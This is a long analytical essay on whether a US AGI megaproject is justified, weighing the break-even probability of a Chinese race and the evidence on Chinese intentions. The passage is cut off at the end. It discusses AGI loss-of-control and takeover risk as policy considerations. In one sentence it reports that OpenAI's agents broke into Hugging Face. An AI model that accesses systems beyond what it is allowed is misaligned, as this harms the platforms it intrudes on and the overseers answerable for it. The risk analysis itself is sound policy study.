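# How much the case for a US AGI megaproject depends on judging China correctly

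## What is a US AGI megaproject, and why does the case for one rest on China?

A US AGI megaproject would be a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly, led or funded by the federal government, on a larger scale than private companies already manage. No such project was publicly known as of December 2026, but a congressional commission has recommended one, and several analysts have argued for some version of it, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Their main reason is nearly always that they believe the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first and might succeed. If they are right, leaving the work to private companies could be an irreversible mistake, but if they are wrong, the United States would spend a great deal of money and give up a good deal of caution to beat a government that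 was not trying to get there first.

### The terms

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to running a research programme. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. People on opposite sides of the debate expect AGI to lead to superintelligence because AI research is itself a cognitive task. A system that does it better than human researchers could help design its own successor, which might be even better at AI research, and its owners could run many copies at once. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, uses this argument against building AGI at all in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). Advocates of a national project use it as a reason to hurry.

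US government usage has made the second term ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in correspondence, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The term now covers even a program that sorts benefit claims, so an American official who talks of leading the world in super intelligence may mean AI of any kind.

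Racing means directing national resources mainly at reaching AGI before a rival, and accepting less caution to do so. A government that subsidises chip factories, or wants its companies to lead the world in AI by some date, is competing, but it is racing only if AGI is its main target and it accepts less caution to get there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This is a demanding standard. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years after 1945 but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

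### The proposals

The best-known private version came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Automated researchers would then compress about a decade of progress into a year or less, and the country that owned the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He thought China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States, and by stealing model weights and research secrets from American laboratories, whose security he considered poor.

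He therefore expected a government project, which he called "the Project", by about 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would work under close government direction, and the core researchers would move into secure facilities. This was as much a forecast as a recommendation, since Aschenbrenner believed that Washington would be unable to stay out once it saw what was coming. He also argued for speed on safety grounds, because a country two years ahead can stop for some months to make its systems safe and still keep its lead, while a country two months ahead probably can't.

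Five months later the idea gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists ten as priorities. The first is that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. As part of this, the report recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with funding, so that work can go ahead "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It also recommends that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those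 orders before any others.

The recommendation contains no budget, deadline or safety condition, and its definition of the goal is unclear. In a single sentence, the Commission describes AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a skilled human is AGI in the sense above, but one that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task is a superintelligence, and projects to build the two could look quite different. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Their vote is some evidence of bipartisan support for the AGI programme, and is often taken that way, but they were approving a whole volume on subjects ranging from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods.

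The recommendation does not contain the word "China." Readers have to infer that China is the rival from the talk of a race and from the Commission's mandate.

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, accept the idea of a large national programme but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for something closer to the Apollo programme. They estimate that each project took about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so the disagreement is hardly about money. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with a single product, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology that both industry and the armed forces could use.

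Most of Chessen and Martell's programme aims to spread the use of AI across the country. They propose wider AI education, advice offices for small businesses modelled on the agricultural extension service, shared data infrastructure, and a rapid expansion of energy supply. They would also fund safety research, diplomacy with China, and technical approaches that commercial laboratories neglect, because China might otherwise find a better route to AGI that American companies had not tried. They call the picture of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, whose benefits go to whichever country applies it best. If they are right, reaching AGI a few months after China would be only a setback, and the US government could misjudge China quite badly without ruinous results.

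### What exists by December 2026

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a megaproject in name. Trump signed the order for it in November 2025, and an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, quotes its description of a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order brings together the Department of Energy, its national laboratories, universities and AI companies to build a shared research platform. The newsletter interprets this as a bid for superintelligence. The passages it quotes mention a race for technological dominance, but they call for investment in "AI-enabled science", which means using AI to make discoveries in other fields. Such a project could be a great success without bringing AGI closer.

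Private companies are the ones trying to build AGI. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column whose title rejects the idea that the AI race is today's Manhattan Project, the historian Adam Tooze writes that AI came out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. Shareholders and customers pay for most of the work, and the companies race each other at least as visibly as they race China. The government controls them only loosely. In late September 2026, several of them signed a voluntary accord on safety controls at the White House. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the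 year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A government running a megaproject would set these companies' research goals, or at least fund them, but the US government is asking them for audits and internal controls.

Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force is a committee rather than a megaproject. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It adopted its charter on 15 October, and Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) explains that this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report to the president. According to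 Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. At its first meeting the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It has no laboratory of its own, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as one.

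"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports his remarks at greater length, including his view that coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". Trump has likewise resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms. The administration therefore already believes much of what advocates of a megaproject believe about China, but so far it has chosen the cheaper policy of leaving the companies alone and letting them win.

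### The argument, premise by premise

The proposals differ in emphasis, but the case for a crash programme against China needs roughly five claims.

1. AGI is near. (About the technology.)
2. Being first brings a decisive strategic advantage. (About the technology.)
3. China is racing. (About China: what its government intends.)
4. China could win. (About China: what it is capable of.)
5. A national project would change who wins. (Partly about China, because the answer depends on how close it is.)

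The closer AGI is, the more the US risks by waiting. If AGI is thirty years off, Congress can take a few years to find out what China is doing. Opinion moved sharply towards short timelines in late 2026. In *AI #194*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes how many observers revised their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline. Mowshowitz thinks some of the revision went too far, and tells his readers to be ready for a mostly normal-looking 2029. The claim that AGI is near is therefore much stronger than when the Commission made its recommendation, but still far from settled.

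Critics dispute the claim of a decisive advantage for different reasons. Chessen and Martell doubt that inventing AGI would bring victory. Tegmark thinks AGI may be powerful enough for that, but that the inventor would not hold the power, because nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. He calls an AGI race a "suicide race". Neither objection depends on China. Someone who accepts Tegmark's would oppose an American project even if they were certain that Beijing was racing.

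Whether China intends to race for AGI and whether it is able to are separate questions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other. The Commission describes a Chinese strategy of self-sufficiency and dominance in a range of industries, including AI. This is competition, but not a race for AGI as defined above, and critics have complained that the Commission offered no real evidence of a race. On capability, The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgment that the two countries are "neck and neck". But that judgment covers critical technologies in general, and the leader varies by technology, so one country could still be well ahead on AGI.

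The danger that a megaproject is meant to address exists only if China is racing to build AGI and could win, so its probability is the product of two others. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst sees a 60 per cent chance that China is racing and, if it is racing, a 50 per cent chance that it could win. The chance of a race that China could win is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Even conclusive evidence that China is racing would raise that chance only to 50 per cent.

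The claim that a national project would change who wins gets the least attention, and it may be the most awkward of the five. It depends on how much the project would lower the chance that China builds AGI first, compared with leaving the work to US companies. If those companies are already far ahead, the project can't lower that chance much. If China is close behind because it steals what they invent, more spending helps little unless the project also stops the theft, which is roughly why Aschenbrenner put so much weight on security. Merging rival laboratories under one management could also slow them down for a year or two.

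Some of the case for a megaproject doesn't depend on the claims about China. Better security at the laboratories, more electricity and wider use of AI could all be worth paying for even if the United States had no rival, and much of the Apollo-style programme would be too. But the reason to hurry does depend on those claims, since hardly anyone argues that the United States should accept less caution in order to cure diseases two years sooner.

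### Two ways to be wrong

Congress would have to decide before it knew the truth about China, and it could go wrong in either direction.

A false alarm means building the megaproject when China is not racing, or could not win. For example, the US might spend $100 billion a year and rush its safety tests, then learn that China was mostly paying for factory automation.

A missed race means not building the megaproject when China is racing and could win. For example, the US government leaves AGI to private companies, and a Chinese state laboratory builds it eight months before they do.

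A false alarm can happen even when the intelligence about Chinese intentions is correct, because China may be racing hard with too few chips to finish. If the US doesn't build and China wins, the decision not to build is responsible only for the difference a megaproject would have made. If China would have won anyway, the megaproject would have lost the same race at greater expense. The break-even probability, which is how likely a real Chinese race has to be before building is the better bet, depends on that difference and on how the harm of missing a real race compares with the harm of acting on a false alarm.

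## How likely must a Chinese race be before building makes sense?

Doctors, like Congress, often have to act before they are sure of the facts, and they have a standard method for deciding when to treat. *The threshold model revisited* describes this method, Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which compares the outcomes of treating and not treating, both for a patient who has the disease and for one who doesn't. At some probability of disease, treating and not treating are equally good. Above that probability, the doctor should treat.

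How probable a disease must be before doctors treat it varies a great deal from one disease to another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy. Similarly, advocates of the megaproject would build even if a Chinese race weren't very probable, because they fear the consequences of missing one, while critics want to be nearly certain first, because they think the project itself could do serious harm.

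### The four outcomes

A real race, for this purpose, is one in which China is racing to AGI and could win. Assume for now that this is a fixed fact about the world, which Washington doesn't know and can't change. (A US project might in practice provoke China to race, which would alter the sums.)

We need to assign each outcome a level of harm. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities. On an arbitrary scale, let the harm to the United States of China being first be 100. Suppose that in a real race China would beat American companies 40 per cent of the time, and that a megaproject would cut this to 10 per cent. The added effect is then 30 percentage points, or 0.30. Suppose also that the project itself does 5 units of harm in a real race and 10 in a false alarm, counting money, disruption and lost caution.

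| | Real race | No real race |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 10% × 100 + 5 = 15 | 10 |
| Don't build | 40% × 100 = 40 | 0 |

The project adds less danger if a Chinese laboratory is already rushing towards AGI, because some of the danger would exist anyway. In a false alarm, American haste creates the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise this point as an objection to their own case for restraint.

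If there is no real race, the loss from building is 10 greater than the loss from not building. This difference is F, the loss from a false alarm. If the race is real, the loss is 40 without building and 15 with it, so M, the loss from a missed race, is 25. M is much smaller than the loss of 100 from a Chinese victory because it counts only the difference a megaproject would make.

### The break-even probability

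Let p be the probability of a real race. A government that builds will have made a mistake costing F if there is no race, so its expected loss from error is (1 − p) × F. A government that doesn't build will have made a mistake costing M if there is one, so its expected loss is p × M. Building is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

With F at 10 and M at 25, break-even is 10/35, or about 29 per cent. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the break-even formula used here, F/(F + M). The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, so doubling both would make the project a bigger gamble without changing the probability needed to justify it.

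The net value of building is p × M − (1 − p) × F. If p is 0.2, the net value is 5 − 8, or −3, and the United States should leave the work to its companies. If p is 0.4, the net value is 10 − 6, or +4, and the United States should build.

The estimate of China matters only if both F and M are above zero. If a false alarm does no harm, the United States might as well build on the slightest suspicion, and if the project does no good in a real race, even certainty that China is racing is no reason to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own figures show how easily the first case can arise. In the version of their payoff table that includes their doubts about both the safety and the benefits of racing, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival's choice is fixed, F is therefore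 zero, and racing is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will race, which is the opposite of what they recommend. They intend the numbers only as a rough ranking, and much of their case rests on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. But a critic who treats China's choice as fixed has to show that a false alarm would do real harm.

### What goes into the two sides

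In the earlier example, there is a 60 per cent chance that China is racing and a 50 per cent chance that it could win if it is, so p is 30 per cent. That is just above break-even, so the net value of building is only +0.5.

If China has a 50 per cent chance of being able to win, Washington needs to be at least 57 per cent sure that China is racing for building to make sense. If that chance is 25 per cent, p can't exceed 25 per cent, so even certainty that China is racing wouldn't justify the project at these costs.

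In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that advocates commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. Even if they are right, that establishes only China's intent.

M also has separate parts:

M = (added effect × cost of China being first) − the project's own costs in a real race.

In the base example this is 0.30 × 100 − 5, or 25. The result depends heavily on the added effect.

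| Added effect | M | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0 | Building never pays |

At 0.05, the project's benefit in a real race just covers its costs. The United States would therefore gain nothing by building even if it were certain that China was racing, and would lose if China was not.

The added effect can't exceed the chance that China would have won against the companies alone. If that chance is 10 per cent, a project that made a Chinese victory impossible would have an added effect of 0.10, and break-even would be 67 per cent. The added effect is also small if China would beat the megaproject too, so a project does the most good when the race is close.

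A mistake about Chinese capability is worse than a mistake about Chinese intentions, because it changes both p and the break-even point, while a mistake about intentions changes only p. Suppose analysts discover that China has fewer usable chips than they thought. They cut the chance that it could win from 50 to 40 per cent, so p falls from 30 to 24 per cent. But American companies were then also safer than they had seemed, so the added effect might fall from 0.30 to 0.20, which would raise break-even from 29 to 40 per cent. p would go from just above break-even to well below it, turning what was nearly a toss-up into a fairly clear case against building.

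Part of the case for a national project is that it could move faster by accepting less caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt the US. If so, cutting them would make very little difference, and any advantage the project added would have to come from money, electricity and better security.

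The harm from China being first is how much worse the outcome would be than if the United States were first. The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks advocates what they would do with a lead of a year or two, and what good it is to beat a rival and then stand by while it catches up. If they have no answer, the difference between winning and losing may be much smaller than they suppose. M would then be smaller, and the probability needed to justify building would be higher.

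### When an estimate of China changes the decision

*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision, which is yes or no. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong without changing the decision, as long as it is on the same side of the threshold as the truth. The decision to build is sensitive to the estimated probability of a Chinese race only if plausible errors would move that estimate across the threshold.

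Suppose the intelligence agencies put the chance of a real race at 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 20 to 40. If the added effect is 0.30, break-even is 29 per cent, and the decision could go either way. If the added effect is 0.10, break-even is 67 per cent, and the United States shouldn't build at any point in the range. A more precise estimate within that range could therefore change the decision only in the first case.

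The cost of a wrong decision also depends on how far the truth lies from break-even. In the base example, each percentage point of p is worth 0.35 units. If the United States builds when the right figure was 27 per cent, it loses about half a unit in expectation, but if the right figure was 5 per cent it loses more than 8. Estimates close to break-even are the ones most likely to produce the wrong choice, but the wrong choice costs least there. (Better information could still be worth having, depending on how long it takes to get.)

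Misjudging the project can do as much harm as misjudging China. At p = 0.4, building is worth +4 if the added effect is 0.30 and −4 if it is 0.10. A misjudgment of China would do the same damage only if the true probability were about 17 per cent instead of 40. Overestimating the project seems at least as likely as misjudging China that badly, because government projects often fall short of their promises.

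### Does a small chance justify the project if the stakes are high enough?

Some advocates would say that 100 is far too low a value for M, the harm from China being first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival" will be at stake. If he is right, M is enormous and the break-even probability is therefore tiny.

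Suppose the loss from China being first is 10,000 and the other numbers in the base example stay the same. M is then 2,995, and the break-even chance of a real race is about one in 300, or a third of 1 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks the chance is lower than that, so disagreement about what Beijing wants would hardly affect the decision to build.

The arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies only M by a hundred and leaves F, the harm from a false alarm, at 10. People who think AGI could give one country permanent control over the rest usually also have to take seriously the possibility that nobody would control the AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. If a hurried national project makes an uncontrolled AI more likely, that danger should be included in F. It also reduces M, because the project would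 carry the same danger in a real race.

Suppose that losing control of AGI would also mean a loss of 10,000, and that the project raises the chance of this by 10 percentage points. For simplicity, assume the increase is the same whether or not China is racing. F then rises from 10 to 1,010, and M falls from 2,995 to 1,995. Break-even is now 34 per cent, higher than in the base example.

When the stakes are this high, the ordinary costs hardly count, and break-even is roughly

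(increase in the chance of losing control × cost of losing control) / (added effect × cost of China being first).

If losing control and a Chinese victory are equally bad, building makes sense only when the chance of a real race is above about a third. That is the 10 points of danger the project adds divided by its 30 points of added effect against a Chinese victory, and it would be the same if both disasters were a thousand times worse. If losing control is three times as bad as a Chinese victory, the project isn't worth building even when a real race is certain. If the disasters are equally bad but the project adds only 1 point of danger, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent, and the advocates are nearly right that a small chance is enough. Their claim therefore depends much less on how terrible defeat would be than on how safe the project would be.

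There is no good measurement of how much a megaproject would add to the risk of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country that races to superintelligence and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses to make its systems safe runs none. The 15 per cent is a judgment about what surveys of AI researchers imply. It is probably too high as an estimate of the risk a megaproject would add, because the alternative to a megaproject is companies that are already in a hurry.

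In their model, a country can be better off holding back even if its rival is certain to race. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the entire prize, and it is moderately uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. Their formula then implies that a country facing a racing rival should pause if losing control would be at least 2.2 times as bad as winning safely would be good. For a frontrunner that would win 80 per cent of contests in which both sides took equal care, the threshold is only about 0.3, because the frontrunner has less to gain by hurrying.

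Those results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the evenly matched countries are more certain about what superintelligence requires, so that a small advantage in speed matters more, the 2.2 rises to nearly 9. The model also gives the country that pauses generous odds of beating a racing rival, about one in three in the evenly matched case. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

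An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's victory more. Each ignores the risk of extinction and races, because both share that risk but only the winner gets the prize. But a country still bears the shared risk it creates, so ignoring it makes sense only if the danger would be about the same whatever that country did. That is plausible when a rival is racing just as hard, but much less plausible when the rival isn't actually racing.

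In 1942, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the original Manhattan Project, later recalled thinking that, if the danger was real, it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Few outcomes could have seemed worse to him than losing to the Nazis, but he still didn't think preventing it justified every risk.

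Aschenbrenner would dispute the assumption that a project adds danger, because he expects the United States to use a large lead to make its systems safe. If he is right, even a very small chance of a Chinese race could be enough to justify building. But the government would have to use its lead for caution after years of telling itself that every month counted. And if merging the laboratories slowed them down, the project would make the United States less likely to beat China, so the worse a Chinese victory would be, the stronger the case against building.

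### Choosing without probabilities

Some people will object that nobody can assign a credible probability to Beijing's secret intentions. Decision theorists also have rules for choosing without probabilities. The University of Hong Kong's *Strategic reasoning* distinguishes decisions under risk, where the decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where she doesn't.

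The simplest rule for uncertainty is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the base example, the worst outcome is a loss of 15 from building and 40 from not building, so maximin favours building. If the added effect is only 0.10, the worst losses are 35 and 40, and maximin still favours building. It would do so even if the chance of a real race were one in a million, because the rule depends only on the worst outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, in a passage quoted in lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics research centre. He complained that it could lead people to behave as though they were in complete ignorance, however much evidence they could collect.

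Savage didn't think minimax regret had the same fault. Gray sets out the rule in *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*. An option's regret in each possible state of the world is how far its result falls short of the best result any option could have achieved in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Building has a regret of zero in a real race and 10 in a false alarm. Not building has a regret of 25 in a real race and zero in a false alarm. The largest regrets are 10 and 25, so the rule favours building.

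F and M are regrets, so with two options and two states, minimax regret means building whenever M is greater than F. An expected-value calculation gives the same answer if p is 50 per cent, but at other probabilities the two methods can disagree in either direction. At p = 0.2 in the base example, building has a negative expected value but a smaller maximum regret than not building. If the added effect is 0.10 and p is 0.8, building has an expected value of +2 but a larger maximum regret, because F is 10 and M is 5.

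Another awkward property of minimax regret is that adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two, as Gray points out in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*. Suppose a senator proposes a joint research programme with China, which would bring a gain of 20 if there were no real race and a loss of 45 if there were. The best possible result without a race is now a gain of 20, so the largest regret from building rises from 10 to 30. The largest regret from not building is still 25, and the joint programme's is 30. Not building is now the minimax regret choice, even though the payoffs from building and not building are the same as before and the joint programme isn't chosen.

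That is a serious fault in a rule for Congress, where someone can always propose another option. The rule also ignores what the intelligence agencies know about Chinese intentions, which makes sense only if their evidence is close to worthless. It still requires an estimate of what the project would achieve. With these costs, if the only options are building and not building, minimax regret favours building only when the added effect is above 0.15, and whether it is depends on how close China is.

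## Is the Chinese government trying to build AGI first?

In the running example, where China has an even chance of winning if it races, Washington needs to be at least 57 per cent sure that China is racing before a megaproject makes sense. The public evidence probably doesn't justify that much confidence. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. But there is little sign that the government is directing national resources mainly at AGI, or being less cautious in order to build it sooner.

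The evidence allows at least four readings, and they predict different things.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No state race | Money and orders go to factories, hospitals and phones, and AGI is a minor research topic |
| Companies seek AGI without a state race | Founders talk about AGI and pay for it themselves, while officials steer them towards applications |
| The state seeks AGI by another technical route | State institutes get grants for AGI work on robots, simulation or brain science, with few giant data centres |
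| Concealed race | Public documents are dull, while chips, researchers and the best models disappear from view |

More than one of these readings can be true. Companies in Hangzhou could be trying to build AGI while state institutes in Wuhan try a different method and the army runs a secret project somewhere else.

### One term with two translations

Much of the argument depends on what the Chinese term 通用人工智能 means. It can mean AGI in the American sense, or it can mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many different jobs, as any chatbot does. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a 2026 forum post, notes that Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017, and cites an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan included a goal of building AGI. The commenter admits that the term is ambiguous and expects people to misread it in both directions.

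How officials use the term is some guide to what they mean by it. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, made up of the Party's top leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, discussed this in an early 2025 staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Believer argues that everybody was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that the Party usually explains its announcements afterwards in its own newspapers. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the Party's main paper, *People's Daily*, referred to the meeting and explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. It added that such AI was still at an early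 stage.

The bureaucracy seems to have understood the term in the same modest way. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of a funding round, for projects that aimed to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, very few by American standards. It grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse, which officials would probably not have done if they thought their government wanted a machine that could outthink every scientist in the country. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives. These discussed brain-inspired AI and other approaches beyond chatbots, but the details were mostly about healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

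Chinese readers of American documents now have the same problem with "Super Intelligence", since US federal agencies must use that term for any kind of AI.

### What the plans tell officials to do

China has already had something called an AI megaproject. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says the megaproject of that period cost only about $300 million and ended up paying for dozens of small research projects.

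The AI+ policy of August 2025 is much broader. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, calls it an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the country rather than a single funding programme or technology project. In his summary, the State Council wants people to use AI in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The examples include smart homes, elderly care and disaster response. One item on this very long list does bear on AGI, because the science section includes automated research and development, which could extend to AI research itself.

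AGI, or general-purpose AI, also appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and swarms, the plan adds that China should "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The forum post concludes that the drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. A more worrying interpretation, raised in the comments, is that officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, so even a brief mention could commit state resources in a way that the 2017 plan didn't.

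DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford project's collection of expert comments on the plan, has evidence for both views. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, and notes military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". He also finds much the same spirit in the US AI Action Plan. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, compares the plan with the government's 2026 work report, which sets out priorities for the year and doesn't mention AGI. She infers that general-purpose AI is a longer-term goal, worth researchers' time but not pressing enough for the annual list.

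Costigan's comparison is probably the best documentary evidence against the idea that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. A government that believed AGI was two years away, and wanted it first, would be unlikely to leave it out of its instructions for the year. The documents do show a state competing hard in AI as a whole. Charles Sun of Yale adds that the state uses subsidies and government purchasing to make its priorities the cheapest choice for companies, rather than telling them to build particular models.

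### Fear of AI in the Party press

Some of the recent Chinese writing that sounds most like talk of an AI race is about espionage and hacking. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers and wants to use China's ability to mobilise resources nationwide. In the same passage he calls for an "application-oriented approach", with security as the baseline.

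Most of the dangers Chen describes come from other people's AI. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his fear that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes and bots to spread political rumours, and that foreign intelligence agencies will use AI to collect state secrets. According to Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on the *Guardian*'s coverage, he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats. Chen also writes that the side with better algorithms for finding targets can take the initiative on the battlefield. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reads Chen's article as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster in using AI to find software flaws and defend itself. That is a reason to hurry, but a state can want better hacking tools and targeting software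 without wanting AGI.

Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services, wrote something similar in November. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he thinks security competition is shifting from equipment to algorithms. He proposes building a national AI network to detect threats and depending less on foreign technology.

An article published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is harder to fit into this pattern. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post also gives reasons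 for doubt. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

Other writing in the Party's theory press suggests that there is no settled line. In June 2026 the scholar Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI is a tool of production, not another kind of mind, and warned that confusion on this point could lead to strategic misjudgment. He recommended a path led by applications instead of the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, though he also praised the state's ability to support long, risky basic research. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a commentary on Qiushi's website described loss of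 control as a risk that more and more people consider real, but insisted that stopping AI development was never the answer. Within about five months, readers of these outlets were told that AI is only a tool, that it might escape control, and that it might threaten human survival.

The *Qiushi* article should raise the estimated chance that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that they are racing to build it. ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that nobody worries about extinction from AGI without first believing in AGI, and the article makes it harder to claim that the idea has never reached the Party elite. But people who think AGI could destroy them have a good reason not to rush. In People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued that humanity must avoid an AI arms race, and that it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right. The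 English version, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", appeared in China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

### Companies that want AGI

The evidence about companies is much clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination. ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3* describes leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting where he told investors that general intelligence was the only problem worth solving and that products could wait. This is better evidence than a slogan because investors usually want to hear about products.

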